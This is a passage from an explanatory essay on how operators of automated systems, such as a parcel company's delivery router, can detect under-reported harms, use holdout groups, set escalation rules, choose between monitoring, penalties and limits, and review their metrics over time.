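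The method can find a group that nobody suspected, but someone still has to choose which complaints to count. In the vaccine example, doctors had already published cases of myocarditis. The test also misses a harm that affects every group equally, and nobody can tell from the reports alone whether the assumed value of b is right.

### People who never complain

A district that sends few complaints may have few problems, or its residents may rarely complain. Liu, Bhandaram and Garg (2022), in *Quantifying Spatial Under-reporting Disparities in Resident Crowdsourcing*, separate the two by using duplicate reports. The first report of a fallen tree shows that the problem exists. Later reports of the same tree show how readily people there report it:

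Reporting rate = repeat reports ÷ total time observed after the first reports

Suppose the parcel company's vans block pavements in two districts, and the company tracks the obstructions in each district for a combined 200 days after they are first reported. Residents of district A send 40 repeat reports, or 0.2 a day, so a new obstruction there is first reported after 5 days on average. Residents of district B send 10, or 0.05 a day, so the average delay is 20 days. If every obstruction lasts 14 days, about 6 percent go unreported in A (e^(−0.2 × 14)) and about 50 percent in B. District B could therefore have more obstructions than A but fewer complaints.

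Liu and colleagues applied the method to more than 100,000 reports in New York and 900,000 in Chicago. Some neighbourhoods reported problems three times as quickly as others. In New York, reporting was faster in areas with higher incomes, more graduates and a larger white population. *Scaling the Queue* (2026) warns that a system that directs attention by the number of complaints will inherit these gaps unless someone corrects them first.

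Duplicate reports help only when several people can report the same problem, and usually only one person can report a driver's back pain or a rejected loan. For those harms, the operator can contact a random sample of people and ask open questions. If the company phones 200 drivers and 30 describe exhaustion, but only three of those 30 had already reported it, the reporting system is catching about one case in ten.

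### Worker reports and outside audits

Workers see harms that customers do not, but they may fear losing their jobs if they complain. The European Union's Platform Work Directive covers people who work through apps, such as delivery riders. It requires companies to provide reporting channels as part of protecting workers' health and safety, and it bans retaliation against people who complain about breaches of their rights. Companies must also give workers a way to contact each other privately, through the platform or by similar means, which could help a rider discover that others have the same problem.

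Companies must also evaluate the risk of accidents and of physical and mental strain from automated systems. Under this rule, a company like Meituan would have had to consider how tight deadlines affect riders. These duties depend on national laws, which were due by December 2, 2026 (The Brussels Times, *EU pushes nations to redefine gig workers’ status with sweeping new directive*, 2026). All but four member states missed that date (Stawiska, *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law protecting delivery drivers*, 2026).

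Outside auditors can find harms that the operator would rather not look for, but they need suitable data. Guidehouse, for example, had no cost figures when it reviewed Meta's housing ads. An operator that wants an audit to find unlisted harms should give auditors individual records, under confidentiality rules, and let them choose some of the questions.

The directive would help outsiders get such records. A worker can ask a platform to send their personal data directly to a third party, so a union could collect trip records from many drivers. Authorities and workers' representatives can also request average hours and average income, but those averages could hide differences like those the Oxford researchers found among Uber drivers.

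People can pool their own data without the operator's help. Dai, Raji and colleagues describe FairFare, which gathers pay data from ride-hailing drivers and has influenced legislation. They also describe a Mozilla study in which volunteers used a browser extension to report YouTube videos they regretted watching. The recommendation algorithm had served a disproportionate share of these videos, and non-English speakers were the worst affected. YouTube responded publicly but never disclosed whether it had changed the algorithm.

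### Long-run holdouts

Some harms develop too slowly for anyone to notice and report them. In 2015 three Google researchers described how they measured one slow effect, people learning to ignore ads. A group that sees more ads may click more at first simply because there is more to click on, even as its members gradually lose interest. Hohnhold, O'Brien and Tang (2015), in *Experiment design and modeling for long-term studies in ads*, separated these effects in two ways:

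- After the test, which usually ran for about three months, both groups saw the same ads. Any remaining difference came from what people had learned during the test.
- During the test, a newly chosen random group saw the changed ads for one day only. The researchers compared it with the group that had seen them all along. Both saw the same ads that day, so only their past experience differed.

For example, if the one-day group clicks on 5 percent of ads and the long-term group on 4.5 percent, experience has reduced clicking by a tenth. The full study, *Focus on the Long-Term*, found that people's willingness to click depended on the relevance of the ads they had seen and the quality of the pages those ads led to. Google cut the number of ads on its mobile search pages by about half over two years.

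A short test can seriously understate such an effect. *The Consumer Welfare Effects of Online Ads* (Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues, 2024) cites a 21-month experiment on the music service Pandora, in which listeners were three times as sensitive to extra ads as a one-month test would have shown.

A permanent holdout also lets researchers ask questions long after a launch. When Twitter introduced its ranked feed in 2016, it kept a random 1 percent of users on the chronological one. *Algorithmic Amplification of Politics on Twitter* (Huszár, Belli and colleagues, 2021) used that group to study politicians' tweets from 2020. In Canada, the ranked feed raised the reach of Liberal politicians' tweets by 43 percent and that of Conservative politicians' tweets by 167 percent. In six of the seven countries studied, the main right-wing party gained more reach than the main left-wing one, though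 the study could not establish why.

The algorithm indirectly affected Twitter's holdout group, whose members saw tweets that people with ranked feeds had shared. This probably made the measured differences too small. Twitter had also used earlier comparisons with the holdout to improve the ranking, so the system under study kept changing.

Facebook has kept 0.5 percent of its users almost entirely free of ads since 2013. It assigns people to this group when they join, which avoids the lasting effects of earlier exposure that Gauthier and colleagues found on X. In 2022 Brynjolfsson and colleagues, several of whom worked for Meta, asked 53,166 users whether they would give up Facebook for a month for a certain sum. The median user wanted $31.95 without ads and $31.04 with them, a difference that chance could easily explain. Yet people with ads spent 9.4 percent less time on Facebook. Someone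 who looked only at time might have concluded that ads made the service less valuable to users, so the choice of metric matters even when the comparison is good.

A holdout should go without the optimization but, unlike TikTok's control group, keep the protections.

### What should happen after an alarm

Measuring a harm does little good if the people who find it cannot change the system. Amazon rejected or dropped several proposals from its own injury studies, Facebook limited a fix for angry posts, and OpenAI launched an update that expert testers had said felt slightly off. An operator can therefore measure a harm, or employ people who notice it, and go ahead anyway, though these cases don't show how often companies ignore their own evidence.

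Google's reduction in mobile ads is a case of "measured and acted on". But Google loses money when people stop clicking on ads, so its own interests favoured the change. An operator needs firmer rules for harms that are profitable to ignore. The parcel company might agree on these before it launches its router:

| Rule | Example for missed breaks |
|---|---|
| Named owner | The head of driver safety, whose bonus does not depend on delivery costs |
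| Deadline | Check the data within two working days and decide within ten |
| Authority | The owner can limit stops per shift or restore the old router without anyone's approval |
| If nobody decides | The limit on stops takes effect on the tenth day |
| Reason for continuing | A signed note gives the evidence, the harm expected and a date when permission expires |

The fourth rule is probably the most important. Without it, a manager could keep the router running just by postponing the meeting. The written reason can be short if a broken scanner caused the alarm, but it leaves a record of who accepted the risk and why.

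The Platform Work Directive similarly requires that the people who oversee a platform's automated decisions have the training and authority to override them, and the company cannot dismiss or discipline them for doing this work. If they find a high risk of discrimination or a breach of workers' rights, the company must take the necessary steps, which can include changing the system or ending its use.

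Pausing a system can also cause harm, for example if parcels containing medicine arrive late, and someone responsible only for safety may pause it too readily. The company can reduce both problems by starting with a limit on delivery stops at the affected depots and letting managers appeal. The limit should stay in place during the appeal, or appealing will become another way to delay action.

### Monitor, limit or objective

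Once the company knows that missed breaks are harmful, it can keep monitoring them, add a penalty for them to the router's objective, or set a hard limit on them. If it only monitors them, drivers have no protection until someone acts. A penalty or limit protects drivers sooner, but the router may reduce the number of missed breaks in a way that doesn't help them. If any 30-minute stop counts as a break, the router could schedule one at the very end of the shift. Missed breaks would then fall to zero while drivers stayed just as tired, and the company could no longer detect the problem from that measure.

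Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom's multitask model, published in 1991, explains why rewarding what is easy to measure can backfire. An employee divides effort between tasks, and the employer can measure some tasks better than others. Suppose it can measure speed but not care, and each extra unit of speed displaces d units of care. If the employee is indifferent to risk, the best reward per unit of speed is:

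Reward = value of speed − d × value of care

If speed is worth £10 a unit, care is worth £8 and d is 0.5, the best reward is £6. If care is worth £20, the employer should not reward speed. When the employee dislikes risk, a noisy measure of speed lowers the best reward further, because pay then depends partly on luck.

If nobody can measure care well, the employer may therefore do better by weakening the pressure for speed than by rewarding a poor measure of care. The parcel company could do this by limiting stops per shift. But the model assumes that employees take some care without extra pay. That assumption is reasonable for drivers and their managers, but not for a router, which gives no weight to care unless its designers include it.

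Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider changing the objective as conditions change. They define an attribute's *sensitivity* as the utility gained from slightly more of it, divided by the extra resource it uses. In their recommender example, an attribute at level s has a sensitivity of 1/(2s). When revenue and engagement quality are at level 1 and diversity and well-being are at level 7, the first two each have a sensitivity of 0.5 and the other two 0.07, so an objective containing only revenue and engagement quality is a good choice. When the levels are swapped, the objective should contain diversity and well-being instead.

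Their Theorem 3 states that if the objective contains the most sensitive attributes, valued as people value them, small increases in it raise utility. Besides requiring smooth functions and diminishing returns, the result depends on four conditions:

- The system wastes nothing, so it reduces an omitted attribute only to improve one in the objective. Without this condition, the designer can avoid a possible loss only by switching the system off immediately.
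- Every attribute in the objective is strictly more sensitive than every omitted one.
- The system changes the world slowly enough for the objective to remain suitable until the next update.
- The designer can see the whole state, including the omitted attributes.

The last condition means an operator cannot replace monitoring with updates to the objective, because it needs monitoring to know when to update. This condition is also the hardest to meet, especially for well-being.

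Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also analyse a system that must leave the omitted attributes unchanged. Any gain in the objective is then a real gain, but no such gain may be possible. From (1, 1, 7, 7), keeping diversity and well-being at 7 leaves no resources to improve anything else, so utility stays at 16. If the designer lets them fall as low as 5, the system reaches (5, 5, 5, 5) and utility rises to 20. A minimum of 3 would give a utility of about 18.8. Choosing a good limit therefore requires some knowledge of the trade-off.

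A limit is usually the better choice when a harm is serious and its measure is hard to game. The operator should then monitor the same harm through a second measure that neither the system nor anyone's bonus depends on. The parcel company could set a limit on missed breaks in its routing software and separately ask a random sample of drivers how tired they are. For Meta's housing ads, the second measure could be the number of people reached in each group.

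### Why an operator may prefer not to measure

An operator's records can become evidence against it, and a company that never counted injuries has less to disclose. A Senate committee obtained Amazon's internal studies, and the Platform Work Directive lets courts order platforms to disclose relevant evidence, including confidential information.

Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that the router is injuring drivers. If the company measures injuries and finds the problem, fixing it costs £500,000, and the records add an expected £600,000 to what the company pays drivers already hurt. If it does not measure injuries, outsiders have a 20 percent chance of discovering any harm, and that discovery would cost the company £4 million.

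| Choice | Expected cost to the company |
|---|---|
| Measure injuries | 10% × £1.1 million = £110,000 |
| Do not measure them | 10% × 20% × £4 million = £80,000 |
| Measure them, with legal protection for the records | 10% × £500,000 = £50,000 |

Without legal protection, the company saves £30,000 by not measuring, even before counting the cost of the measurement. With protection, the company is better off financially if it measures, but the £600,000 that protection saves it would otherwise have gone to injured drivers. Any protection should therefore require the company to fix the problem, and should not cover ordinary accident records that drivers could have used anyway.

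The US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has given lenders a limited protection of this kind since 1996. A lender can keep the results of a voluntary self-test out of discrimination cases if it corrects any likely violation. Regulation B restricts the protection to tests that create new data, such as sending people to a branch to pose as applicants. Analyzing existing loan files does not qualify, so the protection probably would not cover approval-ratio tests like Upstart's.

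A duty to test instead penalizes a company for failing to measure harm. In the example, an expected penalty of more than £30,000 for not measuring injuries would change the company's choice, before counting the cost of measuring them. A regulator also doesn't have to prove that anyone was harmed before checking whether the company ran the test. Earnest's settlement imposes such a duty on one lender. The Platform Work Directive will require platforms, at least every two years, to evaluate how automated decisions affect workers, involve workers' representatives in the evaluation and give them the results.

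A reluctant company can meet a duty to test by running a narrow test that is unlikely to find anything. Sharing the results with the people affected helps, because they can point out what the test left out. For harms that could kill or seriously injure someone, a duty seems better than protection alone, which still lets the company decide whether to test.

### Adding, retiring and rotating metrics

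An operator should review its monitoring set on a schedule and whenever something important changes. There is no agreed schedule, and Rao and colleagues list the best frequency of monitoring among the field's open questions. Two years is too long for a router that changes every month. The parcel company could review its set every six months, and immediately after any of these events:

| Trigger | What to do |
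|---|---|
| A new city or type of customer | List the people affected again, and check that they can report problems in their own language |
| A changed objective or a more powerful router | Work out again what each saving uses up, and check whether related metrics still move together |
| A finding by an auditor, journalist or regulator | Look for the same harm in old records, and add a temporary metric |
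| A cluster of similar reports | Interview some of the people who reported, then decide what to measure |
| A monitored outcome becomes a limit or part of the objective | Add a second measure from a different source |

A temporary metric lets the company respond to a new concern without permanently lengthening the list. After six months, the company can repeat the selection calculation using what it has learned about the harm's size and how well the metric detects it. A harm that qualifies for the compulsory minimum set gets a permanent metric immediately.

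Retiring a metric should be harder than adding one, because the people who benefit from a harm have a reason to stop measuring it. Good reasons to retire a metric are that the activity it tracks has ended or that another metric has caught the same harms in past trials. A long run of good results is not enough, because managers may be careful as a result of the monitoring. Someone outside the team responsible for delivery costs should approve the decision, and the company should recheck the retired metric once a year.

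If the company changes how it defines a metric, it should calculate both the old and new versions for at least one quarter. Otherwise nobody will know whether a sudden fall in missed breaks came from better routes or from the new definition.

Rotating checks give some coverage to outcomes outside the permanent set. Suppose there are 35 such outcomes and the company can check three each quarter. If it draws three at random every time, an outcome affected by a year-long harm has about a 30 percent chance of being checked at least once that year (1 − (32/35)⁴). If it works through the list without repeats, it covers all 35 in three years, but managers can predict that an outcome it has just checked won't be checked again for a while. The company could use the random draw for outcomes that managers can manipulate and the fixed cycle for the rest. When the data come from existing records, it can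 make the draw after the quarter ends, so that nobody knows in advance which figures to improve.
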